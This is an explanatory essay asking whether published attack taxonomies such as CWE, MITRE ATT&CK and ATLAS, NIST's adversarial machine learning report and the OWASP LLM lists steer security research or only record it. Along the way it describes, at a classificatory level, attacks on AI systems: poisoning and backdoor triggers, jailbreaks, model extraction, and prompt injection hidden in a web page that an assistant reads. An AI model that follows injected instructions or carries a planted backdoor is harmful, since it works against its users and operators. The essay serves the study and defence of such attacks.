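# Do Attack Taxonomies Shape Which Vulnerabilities Researchers Study?

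## What attack taxonomies are and what it would mean for them to shape research

An attack taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts attacks on computer systems, or the weaknesses those attacks exploit, into named classes. Security workers use these schemes mainly as a common vocabulary. When a bank's analyst and a government tester both write "SQL injection" in a report, they mean the same fault, so someone else can add their counts together.

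Government agencies, non-profits and volunteer communities write most of the widely used taxonomies. The main organisations in the United States are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government; and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which draws largely on volunteers. Academics write taxonomies too, and had published a grid of attacks on machine learning by 2006. Developers go through the taxonomies before releasing software, testers use them to plan mock attacks, and auditors check systems against them. Researchers use them to describe a paper's topic and perhaps to choose what to study next.

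Researchers disagree about whether attack taxonomies shape research. On the steering view, taxonomies change what researchers study, by narrowing attention to the listed classes or by revealing gaps. Narrowed attention could leave blind spots, meaning attacks that a taxonomy has no place for or that its users overlook. On the record view, taxonomies mostly reflect choices researchers had already made for other reasons.

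### One flaw in three catalogues

In May 2023, a criminal group broke into servers running MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies and public bodies use to exchange large files. The program's web pages passed visitors' text to the database without separating data from commands, so a visitor without a password could send text that the database would run as a command. Progress Software, which makes the program, released a fix at the end of the month. Three public catalogues each have an entry related to the attack, and each entry is about a different thing.

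Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue of individual, publicly disclosed flaws. For example, CVE-2023-34362 covers one flaw in certain versions of one product. CVE numbers flaws without sorting them, so it is not strictly a taxonomy, but other schemes sort the flaws it lists.

This type of mistake is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) as CWE-89, SQL injection, named after the language programs use to communicate with databases. CWE-89 covers the same mistake in a great many unrelated products, and it will still apply after people stop using MOVEit.

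MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what intruders do. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are aims, and techniques, which are means. The MOVEit intruders wanted a way in (the tactic "Initial Access") and got it through a program that faced the internet (the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application", T1190). They then left a small program on the server so that they could return, which falls under a different tactic, "Persistence". T1190 covers break-ins through any kind of flaw in an exposed program, so ATT&CK groups SQL injection with mistakes that CWE classifies very differently. Attackers used T1190 frequently in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* from AhnLab, a South Korean security company.

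A researcher could study any of the three. Work on the CVE entry might take only a week. Work on CWE-89 means asking why programmers keep making the mistake and how a programming language could prevent it. Work on T1190 means learning to detect a break-in regardless of which flaw allowed it.

The catalogues also have different criteria for including an attack. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so it excludes attacks that exist only in a laboratory until an attacker has used them. The catalogue is still large. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates the current version, v20, to 13 October 2026 and reports 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part on company networks alone. Separate parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems.

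### Attack classes for AI systems

Unlike SQL injection, which depends on a programmer's mistake, many attacks on AI systems exploit the way a model learned from data, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. Its main government taxonomy is the NIST report AI 100-2. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, which label or forecast, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images.

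The classes that matter most for the dispute are these.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | A doctored stop sign that a car's software reads as a speed limit |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or a model so that it later misbehaves | Planted messages that teach a spam filter the wrong lesson |
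| Availability attack | Makes a system slow, costly or useless, as opposed to making it wrong in a chosen way | Inputs that cost a model far more time and energy than usual |
| Privacy attack | Learns something about the training data or the model that its owner meant to keep back | Working out whether a certain patient's record was in the training data |
| Jailbreak | Gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse | A request in disguise that gets past the refusal |
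| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator | An instruction hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads |

These classes overlap because some are named for the attacker's method, such as poisoning, and others for the attacker's goal. An attacker who controls part of the training data may use poisoning to make a model useless, which is also an availability attack, or to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. In what NIST calls backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later puts the same pattern in an input to trigger the error.

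Real attacks also use several classes in sequence. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft testers attacked a model that allocated computing resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, a privacy attack that NIST calls model extraction. They then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them on the original, which is evasion. A paper on that exercise could be classified under either privacy or evasion.

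Prompt injection shows how the choice of categories can affect which problems appear to get the most research. Vassilev and colleagues arrange their NIST index by the attacker's goal, and prompt injection appears under four of the five headings for generative systems: availability, integrity (making the system produce what the attacker wants), privacy and misuse. Jailbreaks have no entry of their own. Prompt injection is the only class under misuse, although many researchers treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate problems. Somebody who sorted the same thousand papers by NIST's index and then by the table above would get different results for how much research attention (the share of papers, citations, benchmarks or funding) each class receives.

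NIST based its taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts, and research by its authors, who came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes. Vassilev and colleagues set out to cover "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks". They do not aim to be complete, and mention more than 11,354 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They leave out failures that involve no attacker, and they assign ordinary break-ins to the computers around a model to the older cybersecurity taxonomies. They wrote it for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. They do not single out researchers, although one stated purpose of the closing chapter is to raise awareness of open questions in the field.

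The 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, and includes a new index for attacks on them.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE ATLAS applies the layout of ATT&CK to attacks on AI. MITRE and Microsoft started it in 2020 under another name, and MITRE relaunched it in 2021. Most of its tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder trying to reach a model moves through a network like any other intruder. ATLAS adds two of its own. "AI Model Access" covers how much access the attacker can gain to the model, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparing the attack.

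ATLAS has looser criteria than ATT&CK for including techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique, and "Feasible" means that the technique has been "shown to work in a research or academic setting". A technique can therefore enter ATLAS on the basis of a laboratory paper alone, which ATT&CK does not allow.

The ATLAS catalogue has grown unevenly. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 13 case studies at the launch in June 2021, and by September 2025 there were 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The May 2026 release has 101 techniques according to MITRE (2026) and 57 case studies according to CyberDefenders. ATLAS gained about as many techniques in those last eight months as in the four years before. More contributors and better procedures may partly explain the faster growth. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through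 Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. MITRE also made it easier to submit entries and moved to monthly releases. The number of entries in a taxonomy is a poor measure of how much the danger, or the research, has grown.

OWASP publishes ranked lists of ten, which are coarser than catalogues because adding an item means removing another. Its current list for applications built on language models dates from 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits the list to hundreds of AI security experts and addresses it to developers, software architects, security teams and their managers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks prompt injection first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (an AI system with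 more power to act than is safe). The other seven are risks from suppliers, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (use of computing resources without a limit), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the strings of numbers in which a system stores text for searching), and careless handling of model output. Unbounded consumption is close to what the table above calls an availability attack. The list has no separate entry for evasion.

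OWASP's ranking is based mostly on a vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, reports that OWASP also analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 in all, and that the results differed from the vote in places. Expert opinion about what matters and counts of actual incidents are evidently different measures, so a vulnerability class that looks neglected by one may not look neglected by the other.

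The companion list for agents appeared on 9 December 2025. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker turns an agent away from the aims its owner gave it. OWASP (2025) presents the entries as a response to earlier incidents, such as hidden prompts making AI assistants leak data.

### What would count as shaping research

A taxonomy shapes research if researchers would have studied a different mix of attacks without it. Its effect on a class of attacks is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the share of research attention the class receives and *q* is the share it would have received in the same field if nobody had published the taxonomy. Suppose evasion has 60 per cent of papers, poisoning 30 and availability attacks 10, and that without the taxonomy the shares would have been 50, 30 and 20. The taxonomy has then moved ten percentage points of attention from availability attacks to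 evasion and left poisoning's share unchanged. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, one class can gain only if another loses. A taxonomy that drew new people into the field without changing the shares would have enlarged research but not shaped it in this sense.

Nobody can observe *q*, and the meaning of "without it" is also less clear than it looks. OWASP relates its language-model list to NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and CWE, and the same class often appears in several of them. If NIST had never published its taxonomy, a researcher could have picked up the word "poisoning" from ATLAS, or from the papers that both draw on. Removing one taxonomy might change nothing even if removing all of them would change a great deal, so evidence that a single taxonomy had little effect is weak evidence about taxonomies in general.

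Anyone can observe how well the categories match the papers, but a match can arise in three ways. Energy-latency attacks, the kind of availability attack in the table's example, have an index number and a short paragraph in the 2025 NIST edition, while evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks each get a long section with a discussion of defences. Suppose a count of papers were just as lopsided.

The taxonomy could influence what researchers study. Doctoral students might read the NIST report, conclude that the problems with long sections are the important ones, and choose those. A funding agency that copied its headings from the report would have the same effect. The report could also have the opposite effect if a student looking for an open topic saw a short paragraph and concluded that few people had worked on that problem. If both effects occurred, they could cancel out in the totals.

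Alternatively, research may have shaped the taxonomy. NIST may have reviewed the literature, found many papers on evasion and few on energy-latency attacks, and given each topic space accordingly. Some of this must have happened, because NIST aimed to cover the most widely studied attacks. This method guarantees that the taxonomy matches existing research when it is published, so the match is no evidence that the taxonomy steers research. Only what researchers did after publication can count as evidence.

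The remaining possibility is that a third factor influences both taxonomies and research. If energy-latency attacks did little harm in practice, researchers would have reason to pass over them and NIST would have reason to cover them briefly, without either influencing the other. Agents are a likely example. Companies started using them, and attackers found ways to misdirect them. Between December 2025 and November 2026, OWASP published its agent list, NIST drafted an edition about agents, and MITRE added AI techniques to ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among those techniques. Any rise in papers on agents over those months would closely match the new categories, but might have happened without them.

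The three can also operate together, or in a loop in which early papers lead to a category and the category then attracts more papers. The strength of evidence depends on which of these possibilities it rules out. A correlation, such as a match between the length of entries and the number of papers, rules out none of them. Timing is somewhat more informative, because papers that came before a category cannot have resulted from it. But papers that came after a category did not necessarily result from it, since people who write taxonomies talk to researchers, and often are researchers, and may add a class because they know papers are coming. Showing cause requires a comparison in which the category differs and little else does, such as an experiment that gives a list to some people and withholds it from others.

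A taxonomy might also change how researchers study each class of attack without changing each class's share of papers. NIST's scheme, for instance, separates "white-box" attackers, who know everything about a model, from "black-box" attackers, who can do little more than send it queries. If researchers built their papers around one of those standard attackers because reviewers recognise it, intermediate cases would get less study than they deserve, even if the number of papers on evasion stayed the same. This effect would appear in the papers' assumptions and methods, but not in counts of papers by topic.

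Attacks that nobody has noticed are even harder to study, because they have no label to count. A historian can identify such a blind spot only after somebody finds the attack, by asking how long it had been possible and whether people using a different taxonomy, or none, saw it sooner. It isn't obvious that taxonomies make blind spots worse. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks, and CyberDefenders recommend ATLAS as a way to discover that nobody is monitoring a model's queries for signs of theft. Both are impressions from people who advise defenders, and researchers may behave differently. One place to look for blind spots is between taxonomies. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary break-ins to the cybersecurity taxonomies, and for most of its history ATT&CK had little on attacks against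 models, so an attack that combined the two could for years have seemed like somebody else's subject.

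## The case that taxonomies direct research

On 30 October 2019, NIST invited public comment on a draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a forerunner of its current taxonomy. April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, requested a long list of changes. Their reply, SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* (January 2020), urged NIST to take a wider view, given "the important role that this taxonomy will play in shaping policy and research".

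They offered no evidence for that prediction and seem to have thought it needed none, but much of the urgency of their comments depends on it. If everyone ignored the taxonomy, it would hardly matter how narrow NIST made its definitions.

### Narrowing and gap-finding

Many of the SEI complaints concern classification, the task of sorting inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". Many machine learning systems do other things, such as predicting a number (regression), grouping similar items without predefined groups (clustering), or learning by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). But NIST's draft defined poisoning as an attack that increases the number of misclassified samples. That definition would exclude planting records in a clustering system's data so that it grouped intelligence reports wrongly. The draft also tied "indiscriminate attack" to misclassification, although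 an attacker could also make a regression system give a wrong number for every input. Restricting one term also restricts the terms defined by it. The draft treated adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) as a problem for classifiers and defined an attack detector as a mechanism for spotting adversarial examples, so its definition of detectors covered only classifiers too.

NIST's draft summarised the literature fairly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes it as essentially an attempt to synthesise academic surveys, and the SEI commenters agreed that most of the research concerned supervised learning, which includes classification. They worried about presenting a summary of lopsided research as a general taxonomy. SEI warned that readers with other kinds of system might underestimate their risk because the definitions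 "do not prompt them to consider these cases". This is the narrowing form of the steering view. The warning was about NIST's stakeholders in general, many of whom defend systems for a living, so applying it to researchers requires assuming that they too rely on definitions to prompt them.

The commenters gave an example of an attack that the draft left out. A deployed machine learning system depends on more data than the training and test sets that researchers usually discuss, and SEI counted six sets. One is benchmark data, which the owner uses to check that the running system still works. An attacker could tamper with it to make a healthy model look like it's failing, so that the owner wastes time and money on retraining, or to make a failing model look healthy, so that analysts keep trusting bad intelligence. The draft had a label for the first attack ("confidence reduction") but none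 for the second.

Three readers found this blind spot within about three months of the draft's publication by comparing NIST's categories with their own diagram of how organisations build and run such systems. The episode shows that a taxonomy can omit an attack, but that people with a different scheme can still notice the omission.

The commenters hoped the taxonomy would help people notice gaps in research. They wanted NIST to say openly which definitions applied to which kinds of system, and to mark where research was thin, because "the presence of gaps in the literature can be used to drive research". In this gap-finding form of the steering view, publishing a taxonomy should increase the share of research on the classes it covers thinly. If publication instead narrows attention, those classes should get a smaller share than they would otherwise have had (*p* − *q* is negative for them).

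SEI could hold both views without contradiction because the commenters thought that whether a taxonomy narrows or widens research depends on how candid its authors are about what they left out. A gap looks like an unsolved problem if it is marked, and like an absence of danger if it isn't.

In a small example of gap-finding, Spring and colleagues compared CWE with a list of eleven deliberate ways to make machine learning fail, which researchers at Microsoft and Harvard had compiled in 2019. Only one CWE entry dealt with attacks of this kind, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that mishandle altered inputs. They concluded that there were at least ten more entries to define. This identified work for the people who maintain CWE, but researchers already knew about poisoning, model stealing and the other attacks, which is how those attacks had got onto the Microsoft and Harvard list. Finding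 that a catalogue omits an attack therefore doesn't show that research on it is lacking, or that anyone will do that research.

### How a classification becomes infrastructure

The SEI comments do not explain why experts would let a taxonomy guide them when they know it is somebody's summary. The best-known explanation comes from sociology, in Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications of diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. The book does not discuss computer attacks, so applying its account to security is an argument by analogy.

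Bowker and Star start by observing that somebody has to decide where the lines between categories go, usually after an argument. Other people then build the categories into forms, software, budgets and training. The categories become part of the infrastructure, like the shape of an electrical plug, and most people who depend on them no longer notice that anyone chose them. Changing them becomes hard because so many other things would have to change as well. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," Bowker and Star write. They add that this is unavoidable and not in itself bad.

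The reasons behind a category can be trivial. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record illnesses and causes of death, originally listed about 200 diseases. Bowker and Star attribute the number to the census sheets of the time, which had no room for more. Anyone who later used the statistics to decide which diseases deserved study would have been guided partly by the size of those sheets.

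They call the strongest version of the process convergence, in which people change the world until the classification describes it correctly. Suppose that doctors classify all diseases by their physical signs, record only those signs and offer only physical treatments. Schizophrenia can then appear in the records only as a chemical imbalance, whatever else it may be. The same could happen with attacks on AI. If the standard tests scored only misclassification, and reviewers expected every paper to report a score, little evidence about other attacks would be published. The next survey would accurately report that research was mostly about misclassification, and the next taxonomy would reflect that survey.

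Convergence would make the steering view and the record view very hard to tell apart, because at every step the taxonomy would both record the research accurately and help produce it.

Most classifications also have a residual category for cases that do not fit, with a name like "other" or "not elsewhere classified". According to Bowker and Star, the people who maintain the disease classification scatter such categories throughout the scheme, and never put one at the top level, so that the uncertainty does not fall too heavily on any one disease or place. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes a different rule in the official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand. That list has 77 residual categories, and an occupation goes into one of them if too few people hold it. Star points out that this rule puts "Prime Minister" in a residual category. A similar rule for diseases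 would hide a handful of cases of bubonic plague in one.

NIST's current preference for widely studied attacks is open to the same criticism, since it may leave out an attack that only three people have studied, even if that attack could do great damage. Attack taxonomies often lack even an "other" category, so attacks that fit no category don't appear in the totals. Doctors can code a disease as "other", which adds to a count that somebody may later find suspicious.

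Star also discusses a case in which a category may have held back research by narrowing its focus. Around 1980, doctors in San Francisco began to see a rare cancer in young men, and one early name for the disease behind it was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who had caught it from blood transfusions did not fit the name and remained puzzling exceptions for several years. Public health officials were also slow to recognise that bisexual men were passing the disease to their wives and girlfriends. But the name itself came from beliefs about who got the disease, and Star attributes much of the delay to stigma. Officials with those beliefs might have been just as slow if the disease had had a neutral name, so the category is one of several possible causes.

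A larger difficulty in applying this account to security research is that most of the people Bowker and Star studied had to use the categories. A doctor cannot leave the cause of death off a death certificate, and an American therapist who wants payment from an insurer has to supply a diagnosis from the official psychiatric manual. Security researchers don't have to choose their topics from NIST's index. Even compulsory categories may influence people less than they appear to. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly use the manual's language with each other and with their accounts departments, though often without believing in its categories. A researcher who lists "evasion" among a paper's keywords may likewise be doing so only to complete a form.

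### Definitions and names

If taxonomies steer research, they must do so through something that researchers read, need or get paid for, and definitions are one candidate. If a field defines poisoning by the misclassification it causes, a researcher who poisons a clustering system has to persuade reviewers that the work is about poisoning before persuading them that it matters. This extra work is small, but every paper of this kind requires it.

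A definition can also direct attention to the wrong part of a system. SEI imagined a model that counts the people in a video image and can save a picture of each one. In one setting it guards a door that opens with a badge and a PIN, and in the other it measures the queue in a pharmacy. If the model fails to detect people in winter hats, an intruder in a hat could follow an employee through the door, which is a security breach, but in the pharmacy the count would merely be wrong. The saved pictures help the door's owner check what happened, but an attacker who switched them on in the pharmacy could identify customers. If researchers define an attack as something that makes the model err, they will study the hat problem in both settings and overlook the risk from the saved pictures.

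Researchers had adopted some narrow definitions long before NIST wrote any down. Spring and colleagues report that researchers most often assume an attacker who can make only small changes to an input, as measured by a mathematical distance. They find this implausible in practice, because someone with permission to change a file can usually change as much of it as they like. More realistic attacks, such as stickers on physical objects, tampering with data before anyone collects it, and backdoors in downloaded models, had received less attention.

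Their explanation is that small changes are easier to analyse mathematically and help researchers understand the basic properties of models. It does not involve taxonomies. NIST later put a "small but intentionally worst-case perturbation" into its draft definition of an adversarial example. At most, that definition could have helped preserve a preference researchers already had for other reasons.

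Names may matter more than definitions, because an attack with an agreed name is easier to search for, cite and count. The nursing study in *Sorting Things Out* shows how useful this can be. Hospitals used to bill for nursing as part of the price of a room, and most of what nurses did never appeared in the records. "I am not a bed!" one nurse protested. In the 1990s a group at the University of Iowa listed 336 things that nurses do, from giving painkillers into the spine to preparing a patient for grief, and sorted them into 26 classes. The group wanted to compare nursing across hospitals and to give researchers something to measure. By the time Bowker and Star wrote the book, the group had added more than 50 entries.

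Here a taxonomy made neglected work visible, which is close to what SEI hoped for from NIST. Naming the tasks also caused problems. Tasks that are hard to specify, such as humour, did not fit the list well, and administrators could use the list to monitor nurses or to give the simpler tasks to cheaper staff. A name can also fall out of use, as "hysteria" did in medicine. Doctors then spread its patients over many other diagnoses, and the connection between their cases was lost. Anyone who counts papers on an attack class over twenty years may have the same problem if the field has renamed or split the class in that time.

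Of the labels used in security, the CVE numbers given to individual flaws have the clearest influence. Spring and colleagues explain that when the American government orders its civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people generally take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", which accepts only flaws with a CVE number. Commercial scanning products also tend to work by looking up CVE numbers, so a flaw without one rarely comes to the attention of the people who do the patching. SEI's coordination centre had published a warning that an attacker can make a whole family of classifiers give arbitrary wrong answers, but the warning had no CVE number.

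This is good evidence that a catalogue can direct work, though that work is patching rather than research. Spring and colleagues also asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms did get CVE numbers. They expected that "vulnerability discovery will not change much", but that the number of people counted as doing it would rise immediately, because it would include the researchers behind more than 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2014. They did hope that the CVE numbers would help researchers and defenders talk to each other, and that researchers would pick up some operational concerns as a result.

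Three of the four people who wrote this had told NIST a few months earlier that its taxonomy would shape research. The two positions are compatible, since numbering single flaws is different from sorting attacks into classes. Still, they suggest that a label directs people most strongly when a rule requires them to act on it, as one does for federal agencies but not for researchers looking for new flaws.

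### Ready-made tasks, funders and laws

A precise category can save researchers a good deal of work. The draft taxonomy defined evasion and poisoning attacks separately according to whether they aim at any error or at one particular error. SEI praised these definitions as precise and useful, and noted that nobody had comparable terms for attacks on clustering. A doctoral student interested in classifiers could therefore choose one of four well-defined problems, devise an attack or a defence, and compare it with earlier ones, while a student interested in clustering would first have to work out what counted as success.

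Bowker and Star cite a history of the life sciences that describes a similar case. Geneticists standardised on a few specially bred organisms, notably the fruit fly, which limited the questions they could easily ask. Studying elephants might have answered different questions, but elephants are hard to keep in a laboratory. In computer security, some tools for finding flaws in chip designs are built around CWE entries. In all these cases, the influence of the category is hard to separate from that of the equipment that comes with it. A student may choose to study evasion because the data and code are free to download, and might choose it just as readily if no taxonomy had listed it.

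Funders can turn a category into a task much more directly. In 2019 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began TrojAI, a programme devoted to backdoors, or "trojans", hidden in trained models. IARPA asked for software that could inspect a trained model and estimate how likely it was to contain a backdoor, and it funded several teams to build it. NIST ran public test rounds in which entrants had to tell clean models from doctored ones. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

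In the same year, the defence research agency DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that tried to avoid that kind of narrowness. DARPA complained that existing defences worked only against attacks specified beforehand. It asked for defences against many kinds of attack at once, a theory of what makes a model defensible, and a way to test the results. The teams it funded included one from Intel and Georgia Tech. It also supported shared software, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which sorts its attacks into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. The standard classes therefore remained in tools the programme supported, although its founders had wanted to get beyond lists of known attacks.

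IARPA presumably paid for some research on backdoors that nobody would otherwise have done, so the programmes are good evidence that funders shape research. A taxonomy is much less likely to have prompted that funding, because both agencies issued their calls before NIST published its draft, and researchers had been publishing on backdoors since at least 2017.

Legislators have also adopted the classes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide university admissions or creditworthiness, to resist attack. Article 15(5) names the attacks that technical measures should address "where appropriate". The table compares the article's wording, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, with the standard classes.

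| Wording in Article 15(5) | Standard class | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that "manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" | Poisoning | No restriction to misclassification, unlike NIST's 2019 draft |
| Attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)" | Poisoning | A separate item in the Act |
| "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Evasion | The Act adds both common names, "adversarial examples" and "model evasion" |
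| "confidentiality attacks" | Privacy attack | No definition |
| "model flaws" | None | Could cover almost anything |
| No specific wording | Availability attack | The general duty to resist attacks on a system's "performance" may cover it |
| No specific wording | Jailbreak, prompt injection | The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's "use" or "outputs" may cover them |

The Act's list resembles NIST's too closely to be a coincidence, even in the technical terms in brackets. Vassilev and colleagues give four kinds of attack among the keywords of NIST's 2025 edition (abuse, data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach), and the Act has a version of each except abuse. The legislators did not necessarily copy NIST, because the same terms were common in the research literature that NIST summarised. "Model flaws", at the end of the Act's list, looks like a residual category of the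 sort Star describes.

The wording also raises a problem of definition similar to the one SEI found. A jailbroken language model may carry out the attacker's request competently, and an input that makes a model use far more energy than usual may still produce the right answer. It is not obvious that either has made the model "make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, think jailbreaks fit best under the Act's cybersecurity requirement, which they read as protecting availability too. A court could agree with them, since the list only sets out what measures "shall include". Providers of the most capable general-purpose models also have separate obligations under Article 55, which may help explain why jailbreaks are missing from Article 15.

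The EU's AI Act keeps researchers' names for attacks but classifies the attacks differently. Machine learning researchers treat resistance to attack as a form of robustness. In the Act, as Nolte and colleagues show, robustness means coping with accidents, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 white paper had followed the researchers' usage, and the Commission introduced the split in its first draft of the Act. This could affect research through Article 15(2), which tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Researchers would probably notice benchmarks more than any other part of the law. Going by the Act's own vocabulary, "robustness" here covers accidents, and benchmarks for resistance to attack would fall under the catch-all phrase at the end.

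Article 15 applies to companies more than to researchers, and most companies will comply by following technical standards. Nolte and colleagues explain that a company which meets a standard approved by the Commission is legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements. If a standard calls for tests against poisoning, companies will want to buy such tests, and some researchers will be paid to develop them. The people who write taxonomies would welcome this. Vassilev and colleagues say theirs is meant to "inform other standards".

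Most of that demand has yet to arrive. The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. But according to the dates printed with *Article 15* in the AI Act Documents collection, the article will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Any influence it has had on research so far must come from people preparing for it.

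### What each form has to assume

Narrowing can occur only if three conditions hold. First, researchers must come across the taxonomy, or something derived from it such as a funding call, a benchmark or a reviewer's expectations. This is uncertain, because NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the NIST centre responsible for the 2019 draft, offers the taxonomy to defenders, as a way "to help your organization secure applications of AI". Second, researchers must treat the list as a guide to what is worth studying. If they use it only as a source of agreed terms, it will change their vocabulary but not their topics. Third, the attacks it omits must lose attention that they would otherwise have received.

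That last assumption is the hardest to defend. Attacks on clustering systems may get little study because taxonomies leave them out, or because they are awkward to define and measure, in which case they would be neglected with or without a taxonomy. Spring and colleagues cite this kind of convenience to explain why research favours unrealistic attackers.

Different conditions must hold for a taxonomy to direct research by revealing a gap. The gap has to be visible, either as an empty cell in a grid or because the authors acknowledge it. Readers have to believe that earlier researchers neglected it, though they could reasonably conclude that those researchers looked and found nothing of interest. Somebody must then have the data, money and time to fill it. Finally, researchers must have learned something from the taxonomy that they would not have learned from an ordinary literature review,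 which usually ends with a list of open problems.

A sceptic can fairly object that the people who hold these views assert influence far more often than they measure it. SEI's commenters predicted an effect on research but did not later check whether it had occurred. Bowker and Star spent years working with archives, interviews and meetings, but they studied hospitals and government offices, not computer security. The best-documented case in computer security, the rule about CVE numbers, concerns defenders rather than researchers. Nolte and colleagues hope to inform machine learning research but do not study whether the Act has changed it.

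The effect of taxonomies on research remains unmeasured partly because it is hard to measure, so the lack of measurements doesn't show that the effect is small or that it is large. The view that taxonomies steer research also fits opposite results, and so explains neither. If a class loses attention after a taxonomy appears, supporters of this view can call that narrowing, and if the class gains attention, they can call that gap-finding.

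SEI's condition avoids this problem because it implies in advance which result to expect. Classes that a taxonomy omits without comment should lose attention, and classes that it marks as understudied should gain it. Researchers could test this against papers published after each edition of NIST's taxonomy, although attention to a class marked as understudied may have been about to grow anyway. Experiments on checklists can rule out that explanation, but they involve much simpler searches than those in a research career.

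## The case that taxonomies record research already under way

In the abstract of the 2023 edition, NIST describes its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AML) as "built on surveying the AML literature". Its categories would therefore match the literature even if no researcher had ever read the taxonomy.

NIST even adopted researchers' terminology. Vassilev and colleagues note that cybersecurity taxonomies usually use the term "confidentiality" for the category in which NIST's taxonomy puts stolen models and leaked training data. They chose "privacy" because people in adversarial machine learning were already used to that term.

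MITRE's staff worked in much the same way with ordinary software flaws. Christey and Martin (2007) sorted 18,809 CVE entries from 2001 to 2006 by type and explained where the types came from. As researchers report a new kind of flaw more often, "the CVE project notices it enough to give it a name". Staff then relabel older entries, mostly by searching for keywords, and probably miss some of the earliest because people had not yet settled on words for the flaw. A chart of the new class may therefore show it taking off at about the time it got its name, even if researchers had been reporting it for a while, which can mislead anyone looking for evidence that the catalogue steers research.

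The 2007 figures also suggest that researchers notice flaws that don't yet have a name. MITRE's analysts marked 2,826 of the flaws "other" because no available type fitted them. The largest named class, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers), had 2,595. Some of the "other" flaws may have had a type by 2007, since rechecking them all would have taken too much work, but researchers had plainly kept reporting flaws that fitted no type on the list.

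### A category that few researchers followed

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a command, such as an order to transfer money, to another site where the visitor is logged in. The flaw had its own type in MITRE's analysis and its own number in CWE. It accounted for 5 of the 6,944 flaws from 2006, even though specialists hired to test web applications regularly found it. Christey and Martin concluded that other researchers "are simply not investigating this issue", and mentioned that the flaw was hard to detect automatically.

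A category existed but research did not follow, as the record view would predict. But CWE was still taking shape in 2007, and few researchers may have read the entry. CVE also leaves out flaws in custom-built websites, which hired testers may often have been examining, so this omission may explain part of the gap. At most, the case shows that a category is not enough to attract research, though a better-known one might still have some effect.

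### What else draws researchers to an attack

If taxonomies don't direct researchers, striking early results might. In a paper first posted in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. The result was alarming and easy to grasp, as the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws were a few years later.

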